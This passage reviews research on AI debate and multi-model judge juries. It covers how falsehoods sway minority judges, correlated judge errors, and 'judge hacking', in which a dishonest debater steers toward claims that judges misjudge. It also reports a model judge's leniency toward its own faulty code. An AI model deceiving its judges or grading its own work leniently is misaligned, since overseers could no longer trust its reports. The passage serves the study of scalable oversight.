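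Carro and colleagues also compared minority judges who had been told the truth with those who had been told the falsehood. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges told the truth gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those told the falsehood switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The researchers suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive in such discussions, which would challenge the 2018 premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

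This is weak evidence against the premise. The difference in the three-judge panels was not significant after correction, even when the analysis accounted for the judges' confidence. The premise also concerns debaters rewarded for exposing lies, but these judges had no such reward and were each following an instruction about what to believe.

The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different personas. With seven judges, minority judges who were told the truth gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were told the falsehood adopted the correct answer 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain. The diverse panels varied both the models and the personas, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It also didn't test whether diverse panels would do as well by simply voting.

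### Juries against judge hacking

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds for diverse juries. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a jury whose members have different weaknesses could reduce that risk. Adding more jurors doesn't help if they share a bias.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the claims that a debate might end on. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate will look for one of these. If the debater faces three judges who are each wrong about a different, unrelated 10%, the majority is wrong about only 2.8% of claims:

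3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The debater now has fewer claims to aim for. If the three judges are wrong about the same claims, the figure stays at 10%.

Model judges tend to make the same errors, especially if they are copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between judges' errors on LLMBar, a test of model judges. For copies of one Qwen3 model, it was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 means that the judges always err together. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, the paper's statistical model gives 80.0%, so the two extra judges add almost nothing. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

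Mixing models therefore helps only to the extent that the models make different errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the median verdict of three or four different judges were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. But a jury can be useful even if it is no more accurate on average. For example, the five-model vote that Pombal and colleagues tested reduced GPT-5's leniency towards its own faulty code.

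Voudouris and colleagues argue that protection against judge hacking depends on how the jury performs on the worst claims a debater can reach, so average accuracy is also the wrong test of it. Debaters in the 2026 experiments defended assigned statements and could not look for such claims, so the experiments did not test the main argument for juries.
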